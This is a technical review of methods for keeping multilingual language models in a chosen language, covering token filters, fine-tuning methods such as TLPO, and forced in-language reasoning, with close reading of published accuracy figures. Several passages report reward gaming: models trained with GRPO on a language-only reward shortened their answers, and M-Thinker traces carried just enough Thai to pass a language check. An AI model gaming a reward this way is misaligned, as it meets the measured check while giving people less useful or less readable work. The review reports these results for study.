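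Many tokenizers can split a multi-byte character across several tokens (*UTF-8 Plumbing*, 2025). In UTF-8, for example, the Chinese character 中 is stored as the bytes E4 B8 AD, and the Thai letter อ as E0 B8 AD. If a filter bans the fragment AD to block Chinese, it may also stop the model from finishing a Thai letter. If it allows the fragment, some Chinese may get through.

Zhang and colleagues use a fragment's first two bytes to work out which characters it could begin, and treat the fragment as a symbol if that fails. Ji and colleagues pair each of 1,457 fragments with random tokens and count how often the result is Chinese. A fragment that forms Chinese in 12% of pairs has its weights multiplied by about 0.84 instead of 0.5.

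Banning tokens in the middle of a word can sharply lower accuracy. *Decoding-Level Taboo* (2026) banned the model's two most likely tokens, whatever their language, but only at positions that continued a word. On 100 school maths problems, accuracy fell to between 1% and 5% in all four model families tested. A language filter would ban far fewer tokens, but this result is a good reason to apply it at the start of a word or character.

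Language filters need to exempt formulas and code. Li and colleagues' filter switches to a maths mode after an opening bracket and leaves it at the closing one. *CHERRY* (2026) describes a small model whose script filter never bans digits, spaces or 5,871 code and symbol tokens. The model's Python output stayed intact when other text had to be Korean. Multiple-choice answer letters need an exemption too, because a filter that banned all Latin letters would prevent a model that answers in Thai from writing A, B, C or D.

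Names and technical terms are harder to filter correctly because whether they belong depends on the sentence. Human annotators identified cases where Qwen3 8B had used English appropriately in a translation, and the Language Confusion Gate allowed 86.7% of them. If an explanation needed five such terms and the gate's errors were independent, all five would get through only about half the time. In another set of translations, 38% of the human references contained Latin letters. The gate cut the share of Qwen3 8B's replies with such letters from 46% to 26%. That is about a third below the reference rate, though Zhang and colleagues describe the filtered rates as "not much lower".

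*CHERRY* acknowledges that a script filter can also miss foreign words spelled in the permitted script. For example, a model blocked from using Latin letters could spell the sound of "photosynthesis" in Korean letters, and the reply would pass the filter even if a Korean reader didn't recognise the word.

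## Does fine-tuning for language consistency lower accuracy?

In the fullest published comparison, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowered accuracy on MMMLU by 8.5 percentage points, while a method that retrains the model only where it slips into the wrong language lowered it by 0.8 points. Much of the larger drop probably comes from the training answers used for SFT rather than from controlling the language.

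### What each method changes

SFT shows the model an example answer and raises the probability of every token in it:

SFT loss = −(sum of log P(token) over all tokens in the example answer)

This loss has no explicit penalty for mixing languages. In *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2025) suspect that this is why models still mix languages after training. They followed the small open model SmolLM2 through its original training and found that it got steadily better at predicting Korean answers, including ones with foreign words mixed in.

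DPO trains on two answers to the same prompt and widens the margin between them:

margin = β × [log(P(preferred) / P₀(preferred)) − log(P(rejected) / P₀(rejected))]

P is an answer's probability under the model being trained, P₀ is its probability under a frozen copy of the original model, and β is a constant that scales the margin. An answer's log-probability is the sum over its tokens, so DPO pushes down every token of the rejected answer equally, whatever its language. If both answers open with the same words, the upward and downward pushes on those words cancel. ORPO doesn't use a frozen copy. It trains on the preferred answer with ordinary SFT and adds a penalty on the rejected one.

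In April 2026, Choo and colleagues published token-level policy optimisation (TLPO), which changes probabilities at a single position in the answer. The table shows how they set up all four methods.

| Method | Who wrote the training answers | Tokens pushed up | Tokens pushed down |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | GPT-3.5 Turbo | All of the example answer | None directly |
| DPO | The model itself | All of the preferred answer | All of the rejected answer |
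| ORPO | The model itself | All of the preferred answer | All of the rejected answer |
| TLPO | The model itself | Target-language candidates at one position | Wrong-language candidates at that position |

### How TLPO works

For each training prompt, TLPO goes through these steps:

1. The model writes a full answer.
2. A detector looks for the first token in a wrong language. If there is none, TLPO skips the prompt.
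3. TLPO takes the 16 tokens that the model considered most probable at that position.
4. The model continues each candidate for three more tokens, because one character can span several tokens. The detector then checks whether the result is in the target language, and the candidate gets a higher reward if it is.
5. TLPO works out how hard to push each candidate up or down, and updates the model's weights. Two further terms limit how far the model can move in one step and how far it can drift from the original.

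The size of the push on candidate i, called its advantage, is:

A(i) = p(i) × (R(i) − μ) / Z

Here p(i) is the candidate's probability, R(i) is its reward and μ is the average reward, weighted by probability. Z scales the pushes so that their absolute sizes add up to one. An invented example with four candidates, a reward of 1 for Korean and 0 for anything else, gives μ = 0.6 and these pushes:

| Candidate | Probability | Reward | Push |
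|---|---|---|---|
| Korean word A | 40% | 1 | +0.333 |
| Korean word B | 20% | 1 | +0.167 |
| Ukrainian word | 30% | 0 | −0.375 |
| Chinese word | 10% | 0 | −0.125 |

Choo and colleagues weight the pushes by probability so that the Korean words keep roughly their original proportions, though the larger push slightly widens word A's lead over word B. Of the three formulas they tried on Llama 3.1 8B in Korean, this one preserved accuracy best.

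The loss in accuracy also depended on the number of candidates. It was 4.4 points with 4 candidates, 2.6 with 8, 1.3 with 12 and less than one with 16 or more. More than 99% of responses passed at every setting, so a developer who chose the number of candidates by pass rate alone could lose four points of accuracy without noticing.

Choo and colleagues also tried GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores whole answers the model has just written. They gave +1 for an answer without language confusion and −1 for one with it. Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B quickly began to write much shorter answers, and Gemma 3 4B's answers shrank by about a quarter. A shorter answer has fewer chances to include a foreign word, and the reward did not depend on whether the answer was useful. Choo and colleagues left GRPO out of their main comparison because of this shortening.

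### The comparison

They trained those three models and Qwen3 8B separately for Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. In the main setting, the detector ignored English words, since people often use English terms and abbreviations when writing in these languages. The models wrote out their reasoning before each answer, so this is a generated-answer test. These are averages over all 16 combinations of model and language:

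| | Before training | SFT | DPO | ORPO | TLPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response pass rate, five tests | 96.68% | 99.14% | 98.31% | 97.27% | 99.19% |
| MMMLU accuracy | 55.07% | 46.54% | 52.76% | 51.58% | 54.24% |
| GSM8K accuracy, in English | 78.48% | 59.35% | 75.06% | 73.14% | 79.55% |
| Mean accuracy, ten tests | 58.35% | 50.71% | 55.94% | 55.12% | 58.08% |

TLPO had both the highest pass rate and the smallest loss of accuracy. SFT controlled the language almost as well, but it lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on MMMLU and 19 points on the maths test GSM8K. The GSM8K problems and answers were in English, so the training damaged abilities unrelated to the target language. But SFT barely changed scores on ARC-Challenge, a science test, and raised them from 50.1% to 56.5% on BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning test.

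TLPO's 0.8-point loss on MMMLU is small but probably real. Choo and colleagues report two averages for the unmodified models, 55.07% and 55.14%, so repeating the test seems to move the average by much less than 0.8 points. Each average covers 16 sets of 14,042 questions. Some models and languages changed much more than the average did. The 0.3-point fall in the ten-test mean is less certain, because some of those tests have only a few hundred questions.

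There was also little language confusion to fix, since 98.15% of MMMLU responses passed the language check before training. The comparison therefore shows how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained to avoid occasional foreign words, not when it is trained to stop answering in the wrong language.

### When English words count as errors

Choo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stricter detector that also counted English words as errors, with exceptions such as capitalised names and units of measurement.

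| | Before training | SFT | DPO | ORPO | TLPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response pass rate, five tests | 63.27% | 47.20% | 72.73% | 69.75% | 77.59% |
| Response pass rate, MMMLU | 43.66% | 44.61% | 55.64% | 57.86% | 52.25% |
| MMMLU accuracy | 55.14% | 46.54% | 48.37% | 50.18% | 53.83% |
| Mean accuracy, ten tests | 58.24% | 50.71% | 54.60% | 54.61% | 56.17% |

These must be task accuracies, which count a correct answer even if the response contains English. Before training, 55.14% of MMMLU answers were correct but only 43.66% of responses passed the language check, so some of the correct answers must have been in responses that failed it.

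Under the strict rule, TLPO's mean accuracy fell by 2.1 points, compared with 0.3 in the main setting. Choo and colleagues attribute the wider losses to the suppression of English, which the models rely on for knowledge and reasoning. That may well be right, but the amount of training also differed. TLPO learns only from answers that contain an error, and about 3% of responses to the test prompts had one under the lenient rule, compared with 37% under the strict rule. If the training prompts were similar, the strict rule produced about eleven times as many corrections. Stopping the strict training after the same number of corrections as the lenient training would separate the two explanations.

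TLPO kept the most accuracy on MMMLU, but it also controlled the language less there than DPO and ORPO did. TLPO raised the response pass rate by 8.6 points and lost 1.3 points of accuracy, while ORPO raised the pass rate by 14.2 points and lost 5.0 points of accuracy. TLPO still seems to offer the better trade-off, but nobody knows how much accuracy it would have lost if it had matched ORPO's pass rate.

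Discouraging English words in Korean or Arabic answers also seems to have affected the models' English. Their score for following instructions written in English fell from 69.6% to 65.8% after training with TLPO, but only to 69.3% with DPO.

The SFT accuracy scores are identical in the two settings because the SFT models are the same. They score badly under the strict rule probably because they learned to include English. Choo and colleagues removed training prompts that contained foreign characters but did not apply that filter to the answers.

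### How much of the SFT loss comes from the training answers?

SFT used answers from *Bactrian-X* (2023), a public dataset made by machine-translating 67,000 English instructions into 51 languages and having GPT-3.5 Turbo answer them. SFT therefore taught each model to write like GPT-3.5 Turbo as well as to write in Korean or Arabic. DPO, ORPO and TLPO used answers that the model had written itself, so comparing them with SFT changes both the training method and the source of the answers.

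One result suggests that the source matters a lot. Before training, 99.73% of Llama 3.1 8B's Chinese responses already passed the language-consistency check. SFT still cut its Chinese MMMLU accuracy from 55.3% to 41.9%, and fixing the remaining 0.27% of responses can't plausibly explain that drop.

*CroCo* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) comes closer to separating the two causes. Its goal was to improve EuroLLM 9B and a 3-billion-parameter Aya model in seven European languages, not to fix language confusion. The researchers trained both models in several ways. For some runs, each model wrote 64 answers to every prompt, and a separate reward model, trained to rate answers, picked the best. The table shows the average change in score over the seven languages on tests of reading, knowledge, common sense and grammar.

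| Training on all seven languages | EuroLLM 9B | Aya 3B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on translated answers | −6.3 | −7.5 |
| SFT on the model's own best answers | 0.0 | −7.4 |
| SFT on Aya's best answers | −6.8 | (its own, as above) |
| DPO on the model's own answers | +0.4 | +0.1 |

For EuroLLM, the effect of SFT on accuracy depended on which model wrote the training answers. SFT on EuroLLM's own best answers didn't lower its average accuracy, while the same procedure with Aya's answers lowered it by 6.8 points. Aya is a smaller model, so its answers may have been worse as well as unfamiliar to EuroLLM. But Aya lost 7.4 points even when trained on its own best answers, so the source of the answers can't fully explain the losses.

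DPO never lowered either model's accuracy by more than 1.3 points in any language. This may be partly because it changed the models less than SFT did. Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate, which sets the size of each update, 40 times higher for SFT than for DPO.

Fine-tuning on better answers can still lower accuracy on other tasks. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU questions with correct answers written by Llama 3.3 70B. Its MMLU score rose by 11.1 points, but its average score on other tasks fell by 38.5 points. With GRPO, which trains on answers the model has just written, MMLU rose by 14.6 points without a drop on the other tasks. GRPO worked here because it rewarded correct answers, whereas Choo and colleagues rewarded only the language.

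Chen and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on correct answers the model itself had written before training still caused severe forgetting. Having the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data largely prevented it. They conclude that answers do less damage the closer they are to what the model would currently write. A lower learning rate also reduced forgetting, but the model then learned less of the new task.

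In the TLPO comparison, SFT on GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers lowered MMMLU accuracy by 8.5 points, while ORPO, which includes SFT on the model's own answers, lowered it by 3.5. About five points of the SFT drop may therefore come from using GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers. This estimate is rough, because ORPO also penalises rejected answers and controlled the language less well. A better test would run SFT on the model's own answers after removing any that contain the wrong language.

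The remaining loss from DPO and ORPO may come from how Choo and colleagues chose the pairs. In *CroCo*, the preferred answer was the one the reward model rated highest, but Choo and colleagues preferred an answer without language confusion to one with it, regardless of quality. If the rejected answer had the better explanation, training would have discouraged that explanation. Pairing only answers that are equally correct might reduce the loss.

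Lee and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy from SFT or ORPO on HAE-RAE, a Korean multiple-choice test of general knowledge, history and vocabulary. They trained SmolLM2 1.7B and OLMo2 7B on about 10,000 Korean examples translated from English. With ORPO and fairly random sampling (a temperature of 1.2), the average share of OLMo2's sentences that were at least 90% Korean rose from 30% to 99%. But they left out harder reasoning tests because the models were small, and a question about a rare word needs little reasoning. Choo and colleagues found their largest SFT losses in written-out maths.

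### Tuning only the last layers

Another way to limit the loss of accuracy is to fine-tune only a small part of the model. Tamo and colleagues published this approach in January 2026, after studying which parts of a model determine its output language.

The first experiment varied the language of the instructions in the prompt. Qwen-3-32B answered MMLU questions written in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. When the instructions were in the same language as the question, 34% of its responses were in that language and 47% of its answers were correct. When the instructions were in English, 8% of its responses were in the question's language and 60.5% of its answers were correct. (The published averages for same-language instructions, 45% and 52%, also include English questions.) The model was therefore more accurate in the setting where it responded less often in the question's language.

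The change was largest in Arabic, where accuracy rose from 6.4% to 43.6%. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so at 6.4% the model must often have failed to give a valid answer. The model was prompted to reason step by step, but Tamo and colleagues limited responses to 512 tokens, so many were probably cut off.

Tamo and colleagues then used the logit lens to see which language each layer's most likely words belonged to. In Qwen-3-32B, English dominated until about layer 55, and the question's language became more common only after that. They also compared the model's activations for the same question in English and in other languages, using a similarity score where 1 means that the activations point in the same direction. From layer 6 to layer 55, the score was close to 0.99 for Spanish and French, 0.95 to 0.97 for Arabic and Japanese, and just under 0.9 for Hindi. It fell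 in the last layers. They conclude that the early layers convert the question into a shared form, the middle layers solve it and the last layers put the answer into a language.

If so, training only the last layers should fix the language without affecting the reasoning. They trained the last two layers on 2,000 MMLU business questions in the five languages, with worked reasoning in the language of each question. They then tested the model on other subjects, with English instructions.

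| Layers trained | Responses in the question's language | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.35% | 60.51% |
| All | 99.87% | 78.84% |
| Last two | 99.62% | 74.44% |
| Random selection | 98.30% | 1.67% |

With the random selection, the model almost always wrote in the right language but almost never answered correctly, so a high language pass rate does not imply accurate answers.

Training the last two layers appears to improve both language control and accuracy. Tamo and colleagues froze the middle layers and everything before them, so training could not have changed the middle layers' activations for the same prompt. Their finding that these activations were virtually unchanged after training therefore does not support their claim that the reasoning is intact. The last two layers still shape every word the model writes, including its reasoning, so training them could damage an answer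 even when the earlier layers stay the same.

### Why accuracy rose

The 14-point gain on MMLU doesn't show that language control improves accuracy. The business questions used in training had the same four-option format as the test questions, and the worked examples showed the model how to reason briefly and finish with an answer. A model that had been running out of tokens before answering would therefore score higher even if its knowledge and output language stayed the same.

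Results on the maths test MGSM suggest that fine-tuning can raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to language control. On the English version, Qwen already gave all its responses in English before training, yet its accuracy rose from 66.0% to 95.6% after its last two layers were trained. The training questions were about marketing and accounting, so they are unlikely to have taught a 32-billion-parameter model that much arithmetic. More likely, the model learned to complete its answers in the expected form. Training another copy on the same questions with English reasoning would show how much of the gain is unrelated to language control.

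The choice of settings also makes the result look better. Tamo and colleagues tried 25 combinations of layers and passes through the data, and the reported scores match those of the combination that did best on the test questions. With five passes, training three layers instead of two cut average accuracy (including English) from 77% to 41%, and training four cut it to 2%.

The samples were also small. Judging by the percentages, the scores for the model with only its last two layers trained come from 104 questions per language, while those for the untrained and fully trained models come from 156. The 4.4-point difference between training all the layers and training the last two could easily be due to chance. On the same 104 questions, the untrained model scored 62.9% and the model with two trained layers scored 74.0%, a gain of about 11 points (the published 74.44% doesn't match the per-language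 scores). If 30% of answers changed between right and wrong, the 95% interval for that gain would be between ±5 and ±10 points, depending on how much the changed questions overlapped across languages.

The lightest training that Tamo and colleagues tried, one layer for one pass, shows the effect of language control more clearly than their heavier training because the model had less time to learn the format of the test. It was still enough to put 99.8% of responses in the right language.

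| Language | Before training | One layer, one pass | Two layers, five passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 80.8% | 77.9% | 88.5% |
| French | 74.0% | 78.8% | 85.6% |
| Japanese | 61.5% | 73.1% | 81.7% |
| Arabic | 49.0% | 66.3% | 67.3% |
| Hindi | 49.0% | 23.1% | 47.1% |
| **Average** | 62.9% | 63.8% | 74.0% |

On average, accuracy hardly changed, but in Hindi it fell by 26 points, which was more than half. The net loss was 27 answers out of 104, too many to be chance. Before training, the model replied in Hindi only 12% of the time, so it probably did most of its reasoning about Hindi questions in English. Forcing it to reason in Hindi seems to have caused this drop, much as Wang and colleagues' script filter lowered accuracy on logic puzzles. Five passes of training recovered most of the loss on MMLU, but not on XQuAD, a reading test in which the model finds the answer in a passage. On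 XQuAD, the overlap between the model's Hindi answers and the reference answers fell from 46% to 31%, even though the average over Spanish, Arabic and Hindi rose slightly.

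## What does it cost to make a model reason in a chosen language?

On competition mathematics, models have lost between a third and a half of their accuracy when forced to reason in a chosen language. On MMMLU, one model with 32 billion parameters lost less than a point on average, and two others of that size or larger gained slightly. Smaller models lost more, and the biggest losses were in languages such as Swahili.

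### The trace and the answer

Reasoning models often write their thinking trace in one language and their final answer in another. *Language Matters* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that QwQ 32B and Qwen3 30B reasoned mostly in English whatever the language of the question, but still answered in the question's language. The trace and the answer were in different languages in over 90% of cases. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports the same behaviour in the much larger Qwen3 235B on competition maths. These models would get a nearly perfect score on a language check that covers only the answers.

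Someone who can read the trace can look for the step where the reasoning went wrong. This matters most when the answer alone is hard to check, as with a drug dose or a long proof. *MET* (2026), which trains models for moral reasoning, makes the trace match the user's language for this reason. Qi and colleagues also assume that readable traces help users oversee a model and trust it more, but didn't test this with users.

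A trace is also less useful to read if the answer doesn't depend on it. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* tested this on MGSM by changing a number in the last sentence of each trace and asking the model for its answer. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 gave the altered number as its answer 12% of the time in English and 40–61% of the time in the other ten languages. Qwen3 32B did so only 2–20% of the time. A reader would therefore learn less from Qwen3 32B's traces about where its answers come from, at least on problems this easy.

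### Starting the trace in the right language

Prompting a model to reason in a chosen language often fails. Qi and colleagues tested this on six open reasoning models, four trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs ("distilled R1") and two from the Skywork family. When prompted to reason in French, the 32B distilled R1 model almost always reasoned in English, even when the question was in French. When prompted to reason in Japanese, it usually reasoned in Chinese.

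They then inserted a French sentence meaning "By request, I will start thinking in French" just after the marker that opens the trace. The model tends to continue in the same language. The table shows each score with the instruction alone and then with the inserted sentence.

| Model | AIME traces in the requested language | AIME accuracy | GPQA accuracy | MGSM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1 1.5B | 49.0% → 86.6% | 4.8% → 2.7% | 10.5% → 6.9% | 28.6% → 21.8% |
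| Distilled R1 7B | 48.5% → 90.7% | 17.4% → 8.3% | 25.5% → 19.2% | 50.5% → 48.9% |
| Distilled R1 14B | 40.9% → 95.9% | 27.2% → 14.4% | 40.5% → 29.1% | 68.1% → 63.9% |
| Distilled R1 32B | 46.3% → 97.9% | 25.5% → 17.0% | 40.3% → 33.4% | 70.2% → 71.7% |
| Skywork 7B | 27.6% → 84.1% | 31.2% → 17.2% | 26.6% → 23.4% | 57.3% → 51.7% |
| Skywork 32B | 32.9% → 95.8% | 44.8% → 29.6% | 53.6% → 39.8% | 75.4% → 71.9% |

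All six models lost accuracy on both AIME and GPQA, though the size of any one AIME loss is uncertain. The 32B distilled model gained 1.5 points on the easier MGSM problems, but 94% of its MGSM traces were already in the requested language, so the inserted opening could change the language of only a few.

The averages appear to cover all 121 pairings of question language and thinking language, including ones few users would want, such as a French question with Thai reasoning. Before the intervention, about two-thirds of the 32B distilled model's AIME traces were already in the requested language when the question was in that language too, compared with 46.3% overall. The loss of accuracy for an ordinary user could therefore differ from the published average.

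Qi and colleagues conclude that larger models lose less accuracy, but on AIME this is true only in relative terms. The two 32B models lost about a third of their accuracy, while the smaller ones lost 44% to 52%. In percentage points, Skywork 32B lost the most.

Results for other small models suggest that the loss also depends on the task. *LANG* (2026) used prompting to raise the share of Qwen2.5 3B's maths traces in the question's language from 23.3% to 85.1%, and accuracy fell by 11.3%. *MET* added an opening to Qwen3 4B's traces on moral questions, and the average score fell by only 2.17 points.

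Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7B distilled model on 100 maths solutions in Japanese, Thai or Telugu, which GPT-4o mini had translated from DeepSeek-R1's English. Nearly all reasoning traces were then in the requested language for Thai and Telugu, and about 80% were for Japanese, but accuracy still fell on every test. Increasing the number of examples to 250 recovered very little of the lost accuracy.

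### When harder problems get better scores

Problem difficulty can also change the language of the trace. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, tested eight models on PolyMath, a multilingual set of maths problems at four levels of difficulty. They instructed the models to reason and answer in the language of the question. These are the 7B distilled R1 model's results on the two easiest levels:

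| Language | Traces in that language, easiest → next level | Accuracy, easiest → next level |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 97.9% → 1.6% | 47.5% → 50.9% |
| Swahili | 89.9% → 1.9% | 4.5% → 35.7% |
| Telugu | 99.2% → 11.7% | 22.9% → 41.9% |

In Swahili, accuracy rose by 31 points as problems got harder, when it should have fallen, while the model almost completely stopped reasoning in Swahili. Shafique and Marchisio attribute such gains to the model's shift towards a language it reasons in better. They are probably right, though the harder problems may also contain more notation and less prose, which would make them easier to understand in Swahili.

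The same instruction therefore controlled the language on easy problems but failed on harder ones. Researchers who measure the pass rate on school maths and the accuracy on university maths could conclude that reasoning in Swahili does not reduce accuracy, even though the model was reasoning in another language on the university test.

### Results on MMLU

Tam and colleagues made the best-controlled comparison on MMLU questions. In both conditions, they inserted an opening phrase, such as "Okay" for English, so the main difference was the language of the reasoning. They used 32 of the 57 subjects and averaged the results over four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

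| Language of the question | English reasoning | Reasoning in the question's language | Loss, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 83.1% | 80.2% | 2.9 |
| Spanish | 83.8% | 78.7% | 5.1 |
| Korean | 77.6% | 71.2% | 6.4 |
| Japanese | 80.8% | 74.0% | 6.8 |
| Swahili | 48.8% | 35.3% | 13.6 |

The published difference for Swahili presumably comes from unrounded scores. On MATH-500, the loss over seven languages averaged about 27 points for an 8B model, 16 for a 14B model, 12 for Qwen3 30B and 5 for QwQ 32B. Tam and colleagues also found no significant difference in accuracy on MATH-500 between masking wrong-language tokens and inserting a phrase. This suggests the loss comes from the language of the reasoning, not from the inserted words.

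*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* covers more models on MMMLU but makes a slightly different comparison, between an instruction to think in the question's language and an inserted opening in that language. This is closer to the choice a developer faces, because the baseline is whatever mixture of languages the model would have used otherwise. The table averages the published scores over the 14 languages other than English.

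| Model | Sentences of the trace in the question's language | MMMLU accuracy | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1 Qwen 1.5B | 34% → 77% | 28.0% → 20.2% | −7.8 |
| Distilled R1 Qwen 7B | 67% → 86% | 37.4% → 34.4% | −3.1 |
| Distilled R1 Llama 8B | 39% → 89% | 45.4% → 38.9% | −6.4 |
| Distilled R1 Qwen 14B | 26% → 91% | 59.4% → 54.0% | −5.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 11% → 91% | 68.1% → 57.2% | −10.9 |
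| Distilled R1 Qwen 32B | 36% → 91% | 63.3% → 62.5% | −0.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 12% → 71% | 60.6% → 62.2% | +1.6 |
| Distilled R1 Llama 70B | 19% → 86% | 67.5% → 70.2% | +2.7 |

All five models with up to 14 billion parameters lost accuracy, while the three larger ones lost almost none or improved. For French, the share of the distilled Qwen 32B's sentences written in the language rose from 5% to 97%, and its accuracy rose from 73% to 75%. This is some of the best evidence that a capable enough model can switch its reasoning out of English with little or no loss of accuracy on MMLU-style questions.

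The gains are less convincing. With the instruction alone, Qwen3 32B scored 7.5 points below the smaller Qwen3 14B, so something other than a lack of knowledge, such as unfinished replies, probably lowered its baseline. Even the larger models did not do well in every language. The distilled Qwen 32B scored 28% in Yoruba before the intervention and 25% after it, but it had little accuracy to lose because it was barely better than guessing to begin with.

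The same 32B distilled model lost a third of its accuracy on AIME in Qi and colleagues' test. Many MMLU questions mainly require recalling a fact, while an AIME problem requires a long chain of steps, each of which can go wrong. *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, reports that reasoning in English has a larger advantage for languages with less training data, and a smaller one for leading models than for open ones.

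### Rewarding the language of the trace

A developer can also reward in-language reasoning during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek did this for R1 because an earlier version often mixed Chinese and English. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the formula:

language reward = target-language words in the trace / all words in the trace

When training R1, DeepSeek added a language reward to the reward for solving the problem. The language reward was the share of words in the reasoning trace that were in the target language, so a trace with 190 Chinese words out of 200 would earn 0.95 when the target is Chinese. To measure the effect, DeepSeek trained the 7B distilled model with and without the language reward. The reward kept the language consistent and left maths scores about the same, but coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the lower scores because the traces were easier to read. This test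 provides little evidence about most languages, since DeepSeek optimised R1 only for Chinese and English.

DeepSeek added the language reward to every answer, so a model could earn it without solving the problem. *GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by giving the language reward only for correct answers. Wrong answers earned nothing, while a correct answer earned 1 point, plus half a point if the trace was in the rewarded language and up to another half for following the output format.

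Dobler and colleagues trained nine models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on maths and logic puzzles. They gave some versions a language reward for reasoning in English and others for reasoning in the question's language. In the languages used for training, the second group wrote 94.9% of its reasoning traces in the question's language. The versions rewarded for English still scored 1.3 to 4.1 points higher on average, depending on the model. The gap was widest in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili. It was 6.6 points when the researchers trained on all 11 languages together.

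These losses are much smaller than most of those from inserted openings, but they are relative to a version of the model rewarded for reasoning in English, not to the original model. Both versions went through the same reinforcement learning, which usually improved the models, so a model that scored 3 points below its English-rewarded version could still be better than the original. But training Gemma 3 4B to reason in Bengali lowered its score on easy maths below that of the original model, while rewarding English reasoning on the same Bengali problems raised it. Dobler and colleagues rewarded reasoning in a language only where at least 2.5% of a model's original traces were already in that language. For some models, this left only Chinese, so the averages leave out many of the hardest cases.

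A language reward can also fail if its detector accepts text that is only partly in the chosen language. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) examined M-Thinker, a method that rewards traces for passing a language check and for agreeing with the model's English reasoning. Its Thai traces often contained Chinese and English words, with just enough Thai to pass. A model trained this way could keep the accuracy of English reasoning and a high pass rate, but still write traces that a Thai reader can't follow. *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026) notes that CURE-Med, a medical reasoning method, enforces language consistency on the final answer rather than the trace. A high score on that reward therefore doesn't guarantee a readable trace.

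Setting the reasoning language after training may reduce accuracy less than training the model to use it. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) describes a model that learned maths by reasoning in whichever language worked. Adding a language reward to its training lowered MGSM accuracy, most of all in languages with little training data. Inserting opening text when the model ran put all its reasoning traces in the right language, except in Swahili, with only a small loss of accuracy. The loss may again be small because MGSM is easy.

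### Training a model to reason in 45 languages

In September 2026, Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues published *Building Multilingual Bridges*, the most direct test of how in-language reasoning affects accuracy when a developer plans for it from the start. They trained two versions of Tiny Aya, a 3.35-billion-parameter multilingual model, on the same data, except that one version's reasoning traces were all in English and some of the other's were in 44 more languages. They compared both with Qwen3.5 4B, with and without an inserted opening in the question's language.

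The table shows accuracy in languages other than English, with the share of traces in the question's language in brackets.

| Test | Tiny Aya, English reasoning | Tiny Aya, in-language reasoning | Qwen3.5 4B, no control | Qwen3.5 4B, inserted opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyMath, three harder levels | 18.6% (0.1%) | 11.1% (94.9%) | 39.8% (0.2%) | 27.6% (87.6%) |
| Macaron, cultural reasoning | 42.6% (15.2%) | 39.8% (93.8%) | 37.0% (12.8%) | 37.7% (91.1%) |
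| GlobalPIQA, everyday physical knowledge | 72.3% (28.4%) | 70.7% (98.3%) | 78.6% (7.9%) | 77.0% (94.7%) |
| Following instructions | 52.8% (7.9%) | 50.7% (96.8%) | 23.8% (31.4%) | 33.8% (82.3%) |
| Open-ended writing | 85.3% (10.5%) | 85.8% (95.2%) | 79.9% (15.2%) | 67.7% (93.3%) |

The writing score is a rating by GPT-4.1, rescaled to 100. Macaron and GlobalPIQA are the closest tests to MMLU because they are multiple-choice. Tiny Aya lost 2.8 points on Macaron and 1.6 on GlobalPIQA when it reasoned in the question's language rather than English. The largest loss was again on hard maths, where its PolyMath score fell by 7.5 points, or two-fifths.

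Forcing Qwen3.5 4B to reason in the question's language had more erratic effects. Its scores fell by about 12 points on both PolyMath and writing but rose by 10 on following instructions. Mofakhami and colleagues found that its forced traces were often very long and repetitive. Some kept looping through the same words, which can use up the 32,000-token limit before the model answers. In the languages with the least text on the web, the forced Qwen model scored on average more than 25 points below Tiny Aya, although it was slightly ahead in the best-resourced languages. Inserting an opening therefore lowers scores partly because the model fails to finish, as happened when Srivastav steered a smaller Qwen model into Chinese.

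The order of training also mattered. When Mofakhami and colleagues first trained a model to reason in English and then trained it further on traces in other languages, it reasoned in those languages more reliably but lost accuracy. Mixing all the data from the start gave a better balance of the two. Qi and colleagues also started from a finished reasoning model, which may be one reason their post-training reduced accuracy so much.

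### Weak training or an inherent cost?

Models may reason badly in Telugu because their training data contains very little reasoning in Telugu. Alternatively, switching from English may make reasoning worse in a way that more data wouldn't fix, for instance if a model processes each step in English and then has to translate it.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* investigated where the loss occurs by swapping reasoning traces between languages. The 14B distilled R1 model reasoned about each MGSM problem in several languages. The researchers then gave it a question in one language with a finished trace from another and asked only for the answer. Its accuracy on Chinese questions fell to 40% with Telugu traces, while its accuracy on Telugu questions rose to 87% with Chinese traces. The model could evidently answer Telugu questions when given good reasoning,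 so most of the loss arose while writing the Telugu trace.

The language of the question had a smaller effect. Swahili traces led to the right answer 33% of the time when the question was in English and 26% when it was in Swahili. The researchers also translated the traces into English before swapping them, and the model then usually did better than with the original Swahili or Telugu. They conclude that the model makes better use of English reasoning even when the meaning is the same. If so, switching from English would lower accuracy even if the reasoning were equally good, but machine translation may also have helped by fixing garbled sentences. Because a finished trace often states the answer, these experiments can show that a Telugu trace is bad but can't explain why.

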